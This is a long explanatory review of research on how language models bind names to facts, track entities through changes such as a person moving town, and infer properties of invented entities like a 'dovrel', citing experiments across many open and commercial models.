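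In ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which they lead to different ones. Their examples involve people and what they love to eat and drink, but the design works equally well with towns. Take this passage and question:

> Mirela lives in Dunmarrow, Oskar lives in Veyle, Ines lives in Harle, and Tomas lives in Quenby. Where does Tomas live?

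The second text pairs the same people and towns differently:

> Oskar lives in Dunmarrow, Mirela lives in Harle, Ines lives in Veyle, and Tomas lives in Quenby. Where does Mirela live?

The experimenter runs the model on the second text, copies the activation at the final token just before the model retrieves its answer, and pastes it into the run on the first text. The answer then depends on what the copied activation contains:

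| Content of the copied activation | Answer in the first text |
| --- | --- |
| "The second group" | Veyle |
| "Mirela" | Dunmarrow |
| A pointer to "Harle" | Harle |
| Nothing relevant | Quenby |

The activation copied in the third row held a pointer to the answer rather than the word "Harle" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second text so that its answer appeared nowhere in the first. If the activation had held the answer itself, the model would have produced the absent word. It did not, because the pointer had no target in the first text. The model did produce the word when they copied the activation from one layer later.

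### Why the middle of a list is hard

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms made up much of the difference. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, as expected from the direction of attention.

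Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the position that the copied activation indicated, so the positional signal in the middle is imprecise but still present. If Oskar were eleventh in a list of 20 and the model could use only his position, it would quite likely name the town of the tenth or twelfth person.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula. For each group i, it gives a score to the answer in that group:

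> Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The numbers i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also receive some of the score. The other two terms add to the score of exactly one group each, since 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each mechanism counts. The width of the bell curve, σ, depends on the place in the list:

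> σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here n is the number of groups. The researchers fitted α, β, γ and the weights to the model's behaviour. In the example they plot, the fitted curve started narrow, widened towards the middle and narrowed again near the end.

On Gemma 2 2B, the formula scored 0.95 on average on a similarity measure that equals 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical. A version that used only position, with no blur, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. The 0.44 understates how useful position is, because that version assigns all the probability to one group. Position with the blur, but without the other two mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. Removing position and keeping the other two gave about 0.67, so the model clearly uses all three.

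Position may blur because a longer list squeezes more tags into the same space, which would make neighbours harder to distinguish. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a group's number from the activations. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer. This fits an earlier result by Feng and Steinhardt, who replaced the two tags in a passage with chosen vectors. The model answered well when the vectors were far apart but was right only about 50% of the time when they were close together. Neither paper proves that crowding causes the blur, and crowding alone doesn't explain why the ends of the list stay easy to tell apart.

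Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the effect of filler by putting sentences that mention nobody between the groups. As they added more filler, the mixture of mechanisms at first stayed much the same, but at 10,000 tokens the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism had weakened too. They suggest this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information from the middle of a long text.

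These experiments force the mechanisms to disagree, unlike normal passages. When position agreed with one of the other two mechanisms, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose the group they both pointed to. A blurred position will therefore seldom produce a wrong answer by itself, but an error becomes likely when the other mechanisms are also weak.

### Several facts about each person

Most of these experiments give each entity one or two attributes in a fixed pattern, whereas real texts tend to say several things about the same person:

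> Mirela Tovash was born in Stavrin and lives in Dunmarrow. Oskar Pell was born in Colmeth and lives in Veyle.

Knowing that a town goes with the second person is no longer enough, because two towns do. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each attribute then has its own cell in a grid:

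| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity 1: Mirela | Stavrin | Dunmarrow |
| Entity 2: Oskar | Colmeth | Veyle |

They looked for the grid in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They used a statistical method to find the directions in the activations at each attribute that best predicted its two numbers. A handful of directions predicted them almost perfectly. When plotted along the best two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for entities and the other for relations. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

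To find out whether the models use this grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Mirela to Dunmarrow, Oskar to?" The analogy does not name the relation, so the model has to infer "lives in" from the example and combine it with Oskar. A direct question about where Oskar lives would let the model match words in the passage instead. The researchers also moved an attribute's activation towards thousands of points on the plane of the grid. The model scored the attribute highest when the activation was inside the right cell, and the score fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

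The columns of the grid depend on more than word order. When the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people, the directions learned from the shuffled text still predicted the original numbers well. Meaning also affects the columns. Jobs that somebody "works as" and "serves as" were close together, and jobs that somebody "hates" were further away. Numbering the relations first, second and third would not produce this pattern.

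The grid can also show whether a model followed the text or a stereotype from training. Dai and colleagues used passages in which, for instance, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. They identified the right person from the activation at "female" with an accuracy of 0.95 when the text matched the stereotype and 0.94 when it contradicted it.

### Where the accounts disagree

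The grid is easy to reconcile with the ordering that the 2024 paper found, since it adds a dimension to it. Feng and Steinhardt's account is harder to reconcile with the three mechanisms. They claim that the activation at an attribute contains nothing that affects the answer except the attribute and its tag. The lexical mechanism requires something more, because the model uses it to find the town that goes with the name "Oskar".

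The Lisbon experiment suggests why the difference did not show up in short passages. "Lisbon" came from a sentence about Ana. If matching by name had decided the answer, Lisbon would have stayed with Ana, and the model would have struggled to name it as Oskar's town. The model did name it readily, because in a list of two each pair is either first or last, and position works well at both ends. Feng and Steinhardt's claim is a good approximation for short lists but wrong for long ones. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a single token can represent both the current entity and the previous one, which is another reason to doubt that an activation holds so little.

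The papers also differ on how general the tags are. Feng and Steinhardt successfully moved tags between unrelated kinds of text. In the grid experiments, directions learned from one subject, such as cities, often predicted the numbers poorly in another. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by shifting the activations, and they conclude that the grid has the same structure for each subject but a different position. But their formula calculates a separate shift for every cell, which aligns the cells' averages by construction, so the improved fit is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

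Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied facts that change during a text and found that Gemma and Llama models carry the binding information in different parts of the attention calculation.

### How binding develops in training

Language models aren't designed with tags, so training must produce them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a simplified version of the task. Each input had five items, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network had to output the attribute of the person named at the end, here "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so memorising earlier pairings could not help.

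They measured the result much as Feng and Steinhardt had. At the final name, they replaced the average activation for one tag with the average for the other and counted how often the network switched to the other entity's attribute. This share, which they call the flip rate, was 23% when the network had trained with a vocabulary of only five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. It was also 100% when any token could be an entity in one example and an attribute in the next, but fell to 44% when every token had only ever played one role.

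This makes sense if networks learn to use tags only when nothing easier works. A network can learn rules for particular tokens when there are few of them or their roles are fixed, but handling thousands of tokens in changing roles requires a method that works for any token. In a related pattern-completion task, networks with a small vocabulary first reached high accuracy through simple statistics and developed the abstract mechanism only after much more training.

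The network's design made less difference than one might expect. Li and Webb trained a plain network without attention, and its flip rate was also 100%. This makes varied data the most likely reason that so many large models have tags. But the plain network received the whole short input at once, in fixed positions, while Oskar can appear anywhere in a real passage, so the result doesn't show that a model can read a long text without attention.

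### Does the name have to be familiar?

Experiments on pretrained language models have mostly tested how they bind new facts to names they already knew. Feng and Steinhardt used one-token names, which are generally common. The 2024 paper on ordering also used one-token names, such as Alex and Dan, as did the 2026 paper on the grid. *Legible Failures* (2026) draws its entities from 47 nouns and keeps only those that are single tokens for the model under test. It pairs them with different actions in every trial, so only the pairings are new.

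In theory, binding should work for names a network never saw in training. A tag depends on a pair's place in the order and not on the name, so "Oskar Pell" should be able to carry one as easily as "Alice". Li and Webb's results partly support this. They calculated their tags from half of the entities, and the tags still worked on the other half. But both halves had probably appeared in the networks' training data, so the results show that a tag can move between names, but not that it can attach to a name the network has never processed.

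In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested unseen words more directly, though on other tasks. A model starts with a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. Anand and colleagues replaced some embeddings with random numbers, so the model had no learned information about those tokens. They did this to both content words in sentences such as "The dog is happy" and tested whether the activations of BERT-style models, an older design that fills in blanks, still distinguished the noun from the adjective. The activations did so early in training, but by the end performance had fallen to chance. Apparently the models had come to rely on learned information about each word and had lost the ability to work from sentence structure alone.

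GPT-2 Large had similar trouble with a simple syllogism that was valid for any subject. Its accuracy was low when the subject was a random token, and it stayed low after ordinary further training. The researchers then trained the model for 2,000 steps with about 10% of the tokens replaced by random ones. Its accuracy improved substantially on unseen subjects and stayed about the same on familiar ones. So a model can learn to reason about an arbitrary symbol, but ordinary training had not taught GPT-2 to do it.

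These results probably overstate how hard invented names are for a model. "Tovash" is new, but it is made of tokens whose embeddings were learned in training, whereas a random embedding may resemble nothing the model has processed. The models were also small and old, and neither task required binding.

An invented name usually takes several tokens, which raises another problem. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do not generally store a whole name in the activation at its last token. Recovering "France" from its one token is much easier than recovering "Mandelbrot" from its final "t". Having the name in the context helps, because the model can find the last token there and copy the ones before it.

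This could affect the three mechanisms differently. The positional mechanism uses only the order in which entities appear. The lexical one depends on the name itself, and a last token that holds only part of "Tovash" gives it less to match. An invented name should then cause little trouble in a passage about two people and more in the middle of a long list, where positional information is less precise and the model depends on the other mechanisms. None of these papers tested that prediction, and there is little direct evidence on invented names of several tokens. A simple test would be to repeat the tag exchange with names like Oskar Pell, looking for the tag first at the token just after the name, where Feng and Steinhardt found binding information even for one-token names.

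## Limits on binding: how many entities, and facts that change

A test with two people and two towns is easy. A company report may name dozens of people, some of whom change jobs or move before the report ends. A model reading it has to keep track of many people's jobs and locations at once and update the ones that change.

### How many pairs a model can hold

A model's binding capacity is the number of entity-attribute pairs at which its recall accuracy has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to the level of random guessing. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured it in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* by giving models a list of entities, each paired with a one-token task, followed by a prompt such as "The task for Oskar is:". They counted the task the model rated most likely out of 25 options as its answer, so random guessing would score 4%. A model that scores 96%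 with one pair reaches its capacity when its accuracy drops to 50%.

They tested 12 models with at most 3 billion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them), on lists of up to 64 pairs. In 11 of the models, capacity rose with size roughly according to a power law:

> K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

Here K₅₀ is the capacity, N the number of parameters and c a constant. Doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by 2^0.82, or about 1.8. The twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, was still above the halfway mark at 64 pairs, so the fit could not include it. The fit is loose, with a margin of error on the exponent from 0.67 to 1.25, and the 11 models come from only four families.

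In a coarser measurement of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters, size seemed to matter less. The Pythia family had capacities of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 as its models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The median capacity was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer ones. A recipe here includes the data, the training method and the model's design. The groups overlap, since one older model, OPT-6.7B, reached the test's ceiling of 24 and one newer model reached only 6. Among the 11 smaller models, recipe had no detectable effect after controlling for size, but this is weak evidence against an effect because only three of those models were recent.

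A capacity of 3 means little, because a model that picked a listed task at random, without linking tasks to people, would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three. The figures also depend on the test. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 in the coarser measurement and 38 in the finer one.

These results come from small open models, not the much larger ones most people use. They also cover only one kind of recall, in which the model looks up a fact that never changes and answers with one token. Even this recall is fragile. When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between a list of eight pairs and the question, median recall across eight models fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also trained a 5-million-parameter network on this task alone, and it learned to handle nearly four pairs, about as many as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The two figures come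 from different measures, but it is unlikely that size alone limits Pythia to so few pairs.

At capacity, a model is wrong about half the time, so a user can't rely on it for that many facts. Many tasks also need several facts at once. If a model recalls each of ten facts with 95% accuracy, its chance of getting all ten right is between 50% and 95%, depending on how often its errors coincide. If the errors are independent, the chance is about 60%.

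### Two people on one token

When a text moves on from Mirela to Oskar, the activations in Oskar's sentence still hold information about Mirela. For *Slot Machines*, researchers gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read these traits from the activations at the full stops. A single classifier used for every character was 30% accurate. Adding a second raised accuracy to 47%, because the model stores the trait of the character it is reading about in one form (the "current-entity slot") and the trait of the character before in another (the "prior-entity slot"). The traits of characters from further back were harder to read, except for those of the first character in the list.

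The model uses the previous-entity slot for only some purposes. When asked who came after Alice, it uses the information about Alice stored in the next person's sentence, and patching that information shifted the answer towards a different name. It also uses the slot to detect that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits. But patching the slot had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone was tall or what the tall person was called. The model took those answers from the tall person's own sentence, even though a classifier could also decode them from the slot.

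This could matter when a sentence forces two facts onto the same word:

> Mirela repairs and Oskar sells clocks. Oskar repairs and Mirela sells lamps.

To work out that Oskar repairs lamps, a model has to link "clocks" both to Mirela as repairer and to Oskar as seller, and "clocks" is the first token where it can complete either link. The researchers used sentences of this form about people who prepare and consume food and drinks. Even 75% accuracy would not show that a model could do the task, since it could store one link per object and guess the other. Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently.

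Most models scored almost perfectly when four separate sentences gave the same facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the food and can carry its own link. These results suggest that the vocabulary was not the problem. The models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that can reason in writing will often split the sentence in two first. Nobody has shown how the two successful models manage without this step. They may spread the links over neighbouring tokens, so that no single token has to store both.

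### Facts that change

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the box task that many later studies of changing facts have used. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 changes, such as moving a book from one box to another. The model then has to complete a sentence about what a given box contains. Following things through such changes is called entity tracking.

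Kim and Schuster designed a new task because of a problem they found in an earlier study, in which researchers had correctly read the states of about 75% of the entities in a text from a model's activations. In one of that study's main experiments, which concerned beakers of coloured liquid, 87.6% of the cases were trivial because the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty. Accuracy in the remaining cases was 3.1%. A test of tracking therefore has to score unchanged entities separately, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description. On the box task, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on code as well as text, could do more than copy. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, then found that training on code improves the skill.

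The box task may have made tracking look rarer than it is. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves up to four objects. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations, one of which took an object from the wrong place. People who had 40 seconds to read each story before choosing between the two were right 79% of the time, and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 89.6%, and two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. These results are compatible with Pythia's low capacity on long lists, because the stories involve few objects and choosing between two continuations is easier than producing an answer.

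The stories also provide some of the missing evidence on unfamiliar names. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "pothlard" and "gallel", and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its usual level. Models can therefore keep track of things with unfamiliar names, at least in a short text.

### Oskar moves to Dunmarrow

Suppose the passage about Mirela and Oskar has a third sentence:

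> In March, Oskar moves his workshop to Dunmarrow.

The evidence suggests that a model leaves the original pairs alone and takes Oskar's move into account only when asked, rather than revising its record as soon as it reads the third sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the end of box-task texts. The classifiers could tell whether an object was in the box named in the question with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but they identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time. The model had gathered what it needed for one answer without working out where every object was.

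Oh and Demberg traced the process in texts where two boxes exchange their contents. They call it retrieval-conditioned rebinding. If Mirela and Oskar had exchanged towns, it would work like this, with their tags numbered 0 and 1 as before:

1. The model leaves both original pairs as they were.
2. When the question names Oskar, the model starts from his tag, 1.
3. Information about the exchange redirects it from 1 to 0.
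4. It retrieves the town with tag 0, which is Dunmarrow.

The original objects affected the answer directly from their first mention in the text. Patching the last token before the answer also changed the result more than patching the full stop after the exchange, as one would expect if the redirection happens late. Each layer's attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. In Gemma 2 9B, Oh and Demberg found a rebinding circuit of 38 heads, out of 672, that accounts for most of the model's accuracy on this task. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model still answered with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. They found similar circuits in three other models, but tested only lettered boxes and one-token objects, with one or two exchanges.

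Mirela stays where she is, so Oskar's move is not an exchange, and the third sentence has to override the second for Oskar alone. If it doesn't, the model retrieves the pair from the second sentence and answers "Veyle". That answer comes from a stale binding, one that was correct for Oskar until the text replaced it. The original pair stays in the activations, so the old answer remains available however clearly the text announces the move.

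Models can also make errors when a text removes an object from a box. Tang and colleagues found that the models mark the object itself as removed, not only its link to that box. They predicted that this would cause errors, then tested for them. When a text put a pill in each of two boxes and then removed one, CodeLlama-13B also omitted the pill in the other box in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. When a text removed an object and later put it in a different box, CodeLlama-13B omitted it 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1%.

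Stale answers are much more common in long conversations designed to provoke them. For *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 conversations in which facts, rules and calculated quantities change. For each question, they worked out in advance the current answer and the stale answer that a reader who missed a change would give, usually an outdated value. With the whole conversation in context and written reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.5-9B gave the stale answer about 65% of the time and the current one 15%. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, was right 28% of the time. None of these is a leading model, and the conversations contain deliberate traps, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

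Fan and colleagues also had models write out the history of each relevant value, in order, before answering. In tests with six systems for storing and searching past conversations, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. Of those points, 15 to 32 came from the ordered history, and the rest from having the model write out relevant information at all.

### Somebody else's fact, or nobody's

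A model makes a binding error when it attributes to Oskar a fact that the text states about someone else, and it confabulates when the text doesn't state that fact about anyone. The two errors need different remedies because a model that makes a binding error has the right information in the text but connects it incorrectly.

The move to Dunmarrow makes a poor test for telling them apart. A model that confused Oskar with Mirela would also answer "Dunmarrow", and the tester would mark it correct. Each kind of mistake should lead to a different answer, so the tester could add Ines, who lives in Harle, and have Oskar move to Quenby instead:

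| Answer to "Where does Oskar work now?" | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Quenby | Correct |
| Veyle | Stale binding |
| Dunmarrow or Harle | Binding error |
| Lisbon | Confabulation |

A single answer of "Harle" doesn't show whether the model confused Oskar with Ines or picked a town from the passage at random. The tester can find out by running many versions with the towns reassigned. If the model keeps answering with Ines's new town, it is confusing the two people, whereas random picks will be spread across all the towns. Unusual town names help too, because a model is unlikely to invent "Harle" by chance. "France" would be a borderline case, since the model may have taken it from stored facts about the real river.

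The kind of error a model makes can also change as a text gets more demanding. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models streams of updates to 46 categories, such as "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from further back, and with the most updates, a growing share had never appeared in the text. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly. A model whose only errors on a short test are outdated values may therefore invent values on a longer text.

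## What a model infers about a new entity beyond what it was told

Even a short description of a new entity supports conclusions that it does not state. Take an invented animal:

> A dovrel is a bird. Dovrels have blue feet.

Most people who read that a dovrel is a bird would conclude that dovrels hatch from eggs, because birds do. This is a warranted inference, a conclusion that the text and reliable general knowledge together make likely but not necessarily certain. For example, a reader can infer that dovrels probably fly, because most birds do, but should drop that conclusion on learning that a dovrel is a kind of penguin.

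Suppose a passage says that dovrels are birds with blue feet. Overgeneralization means extending a property further than the evidence supports, for example by concluding that birds in general have blue feet. Leakage means giving an entity a property that belongs to a different one. If the passage also mentions a lizard called a tessock, a model might say that the tessock has blue feet. Binding errors are one cause of leakage within a text, but a property can also leak from stored knowledge. For example, a model might say that dovrels dive for fish because the blue-footed booby, a real seabird, does.

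### How far people extend a new word or fact

A toddler who has learned the word "dog" may also use it for cows and horses. Psychologists call this overextension. The child may know that a cow isn't a dog but use the nearest word they have because they can't yet say "cow".

*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) ran a comparable test on models that take images as well as text. The models were given a made-up name for an object, then shown altered versions of it. Models that adopted the name kept using it as the object changed, but less and less often. They used made-up names most for unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones, much as children tend to apply a new word to an object they can't yet name. It is harder to judge whether the models applied the names too broadly, because there is no correct answer to how much a dax can change and still be a dax.

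The sentence "Dovrels have blue feet" is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many members it covers. In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman reported four experiments on how adults understand generics about invented animals. People who read "Lorches have purple feathers" took it to apply to nearly all lorches. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) also write that adults expect a generic to hold for the great majority of a kind. But people in the 2010 experiments also accepted the sentence as true when only 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers, and they accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties even more readily.

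A claim can therefore become stronger as it passes from one person to another. Somebody who has seen blue feet on three dovrels out of ten may write that dovrels have blue feet, and a reader will expect nearly all dovrels to have them. In *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out that this could help explain how stereotypes spread, although researchers knew little about whether the same pattern holds for social groups.

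Like people, some models extend a new property to an individual more or less readily depending on how the generalisation is worded. In 2002 Gelman, Star and Flukes found that adults and children aged four and over were most likely to extend a property to a particular bear after hearing that "all bears" have it, less likely after "bears", and least likely after "some bears". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment with models in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*. Of the ten models they began with, only the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL could reliably recognise the categories in pictures and tell "all" from "some". Across 72,000 prompts about properties such as having "the T9 hormone", both models showed the same order as people. In the middle layers of the larger model, the activations for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears", so the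 model was responding to more than the particular words.

However, the bears were familiar and only the property was new. Padmanabhan and colleagues also didn't measure what share of bears the models applied a generic to, so the result can't show whether models overgeneralize from generics as much as people do.

### What a dovrel inherits from other birds

A kind usually has the properties of the broader kind it belongs to, which psychologists call property inheritance. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether models apply this to invented animals. With the dovrel in place of their made-up words, one of their items would compare these two texts:

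> A dovrel is a robin. Therefore, a dovrel can fly.
>
> A dovrel is a penguin. Therefore, a dovrel can fly.

A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability in the first text than in the second. The 22 models scored 68.9% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that success was accidental. When a model wrongly rated "can fly" as more likely for a penguin than for a robin, it still got the matching item about the invented animal right 41.3% of the time. Those correct answers can't have come from inheritance, because the model had the underlying fact wrong.

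Misra and colleagues then added a second invented animal as a distractor:

> A dovrel is a robin. A tessock is a penguin. Therefore, a dovrel can fly.

Here the model should assign a higher probability to "a dovrel can fly" than to "a tessock can fly". Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the distractor came first, and to 47.2% when it came in between, as it does here. Among models that predict text from left to right, the larger ones did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored as much as 26.2 points below the 50% expected from guessing, even on items where it got the fact about the real animals right. A score that low means the model usually attributed the robin's ability to fly to the tessock, the animal mentioned last.

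These models are now old, and the problem began to shrink within two years. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models instructions and up to six worked examples. On the original wording, accuracy rose to about the level of the models' knowledge of real animals. But when the task was reworded as a question about which of the two animals had the property, many models chose by position, picking the first animal if it had been correct in every example. Models post-trained to follow instructions were less prone to this, though one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the first animal even when the second had been correct in every example. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes many weaknesses of models as over- or undergeneralization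 of patterns in text. This is a clear case, because the models applied a rule about word order that had worked in the examples instead of the rule about animals.

More recent models infer inherited properties much more reliably, though not perfectly. For *DERELAB* (2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino generated hierarchies of invented categories and revealed facts about them one at a time. For example, a model might read that korbs have hollow beaks and that dovrels and marrets are both kinds of korb. If it then reads that marrets lack hollow beaks, it should still conclude that dovrels have them, because the exception applies only to marrets. After each new fact, the model had to answer yes, no or unknown. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% and 96.6% on the easy versions of two inheritance tests, and 70.5% and 80.3% on the hard versions, which had larger hierarchies. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8%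 and 39.7% on the hard versions, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing.

Sadhu and colleagues also studied how models revise conclusions drawn from general rules with exceptions. Nearly all of the nine models handled new evidence more accurately when it supported their current answer than when it counted against it. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened a conclusion but then repeated the conclusion. A model that has inferred that dovrels fly may therefore continue to give that answer after the text has provided good reason to doubt it.

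Texts often imply what kind of thing something is without stating it. For instance, "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are wugs. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open models on sentences like this, using connecting words such as "because" and "although". The best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason in writing, got 82% of the "for example" type right, but most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every model scored close to 50% on sentences such as "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", which should imply that wugs are leafy vegetables. Brubaker and colleagues concede that this inference depends on treating the property as all or nothing, so it is less secure than the scoring assumes.

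Replacing the invented words with real ones such as "mangos" and "kale" raised accuracy. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, which had not been true for the invented words. A larger model has learned more about mangos in training, so it can often answer correctly without inferring what "because" implies. Tests on familiar things can therefore overstate how well a model will infer facts about an invented one such as a dovrel.

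### What a model can tell from a name

Brubaker and colleagues' sentences use names such as Daxburgh and Fepopolis for invented places and Wugfest and Blicketbash for invented events, so readers can tell which are towns without being told. It is reasonable to infer that Daxburgh is a town, because real towns have similar names, but the name is no evidence of its population or founding date.

Drug names carry more information because an international naming system assigns endings to classes of drug. Names ending in "-olol" usually belong to beta blockers, such as propranolol, which slow the heart. A model that reads about a new drug called dovrolol can reasonably say that it is probably a beta blocker and that such drugs tend to lower blood pressure. If the model gave a dose or listed the diseases the drug is approved to treat, it would be making those details up. It also needs to say "probably"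 because stanozolol, an anabolic steroid, has the same ending.

With people, it depends on the attribute. The passage about Oskar Pell never states that he is a man, but most readers will assume so, and since nearly everybody called Oskar is male, they will seldom be wrong. Nationality is much less certain, because the name is common in several countries and people keep their names when they move. The strength of such evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

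> odds after seeing the name = odds before × (how common the name is in the group ÷ how common it is outside it)

Suppose that one in 100 people in a town is Polish and that a certain name is 20 times as common among Poles as among everybody else there. Learning that somebody has that name raises the odds that they are Polish from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. The name is strong evidence, but the person is still probably not Polish. A model that infers "a Polish engineer" from a Polish-sounding name alone has failed to account for how few Poles there are and has added an occupation without evidence.

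The names of invented kinds can mislead an experiment in the same way. "Wug" comes from a famous test of children's grammar and appears in training data, often as the name of a cartoon bird, so a model might say that wugs have wings for that reason alone. Misra and colleagues repeated the *COMPS* tests with randomly generated words. Overall accuracy was similar, so the familiar made-up words had not produced the main results, but changing the words changed the models' preferences 20% of the time on average.

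### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

A developer who wants a model to answer questions about dovrels can put the facts in the model's context or fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing its training on text that contains them. The model can usually infer more from a fact in its context than from one it was fine-tuned on.

The best-known evidence is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named. A model fine-tuned on a sentence such as "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", although the answer follows directly from that sentence. Models answer easily when the same sentence is in the prompt.

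Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same facts. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on each of several datasets. Separately, they gave the model the dataset in its prompt, or an eighth of the documents when the dataset was very large. They compared the probability the model assigned to the correct answer with the probability it assigned to wrong ones.

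| Dataset | Content | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples; for the tested people, the name always comes before the description | Reversals nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Simple comparisons | 100 statements that one made-up thing is, say, heavier than another, each repeated ten times | Context better at reversals, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Context much better, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
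| Hierarchy of kinds | 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short documents | Context moderately better at reversals and syllogisms, hardly better for kinds with only one known fact |

A model that had learned nothing about the reversed facts would have scored about 25% on the celebrities by guessing among four names, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description, because it had learned which names tend to come last in a sentence.

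The way models learn and read may explain why context helps. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more likely after the name but does little to make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model has activations for both parts, and attention can use whichever part the question mentions to find the other. Context also helps with syllogisms because both statements are available in the same run, whereas a model relying only on its weights must recall one statement before combining it with the other. This explanation fits the results, but Lampinen and colleagues measured answers and did not examine the activations.

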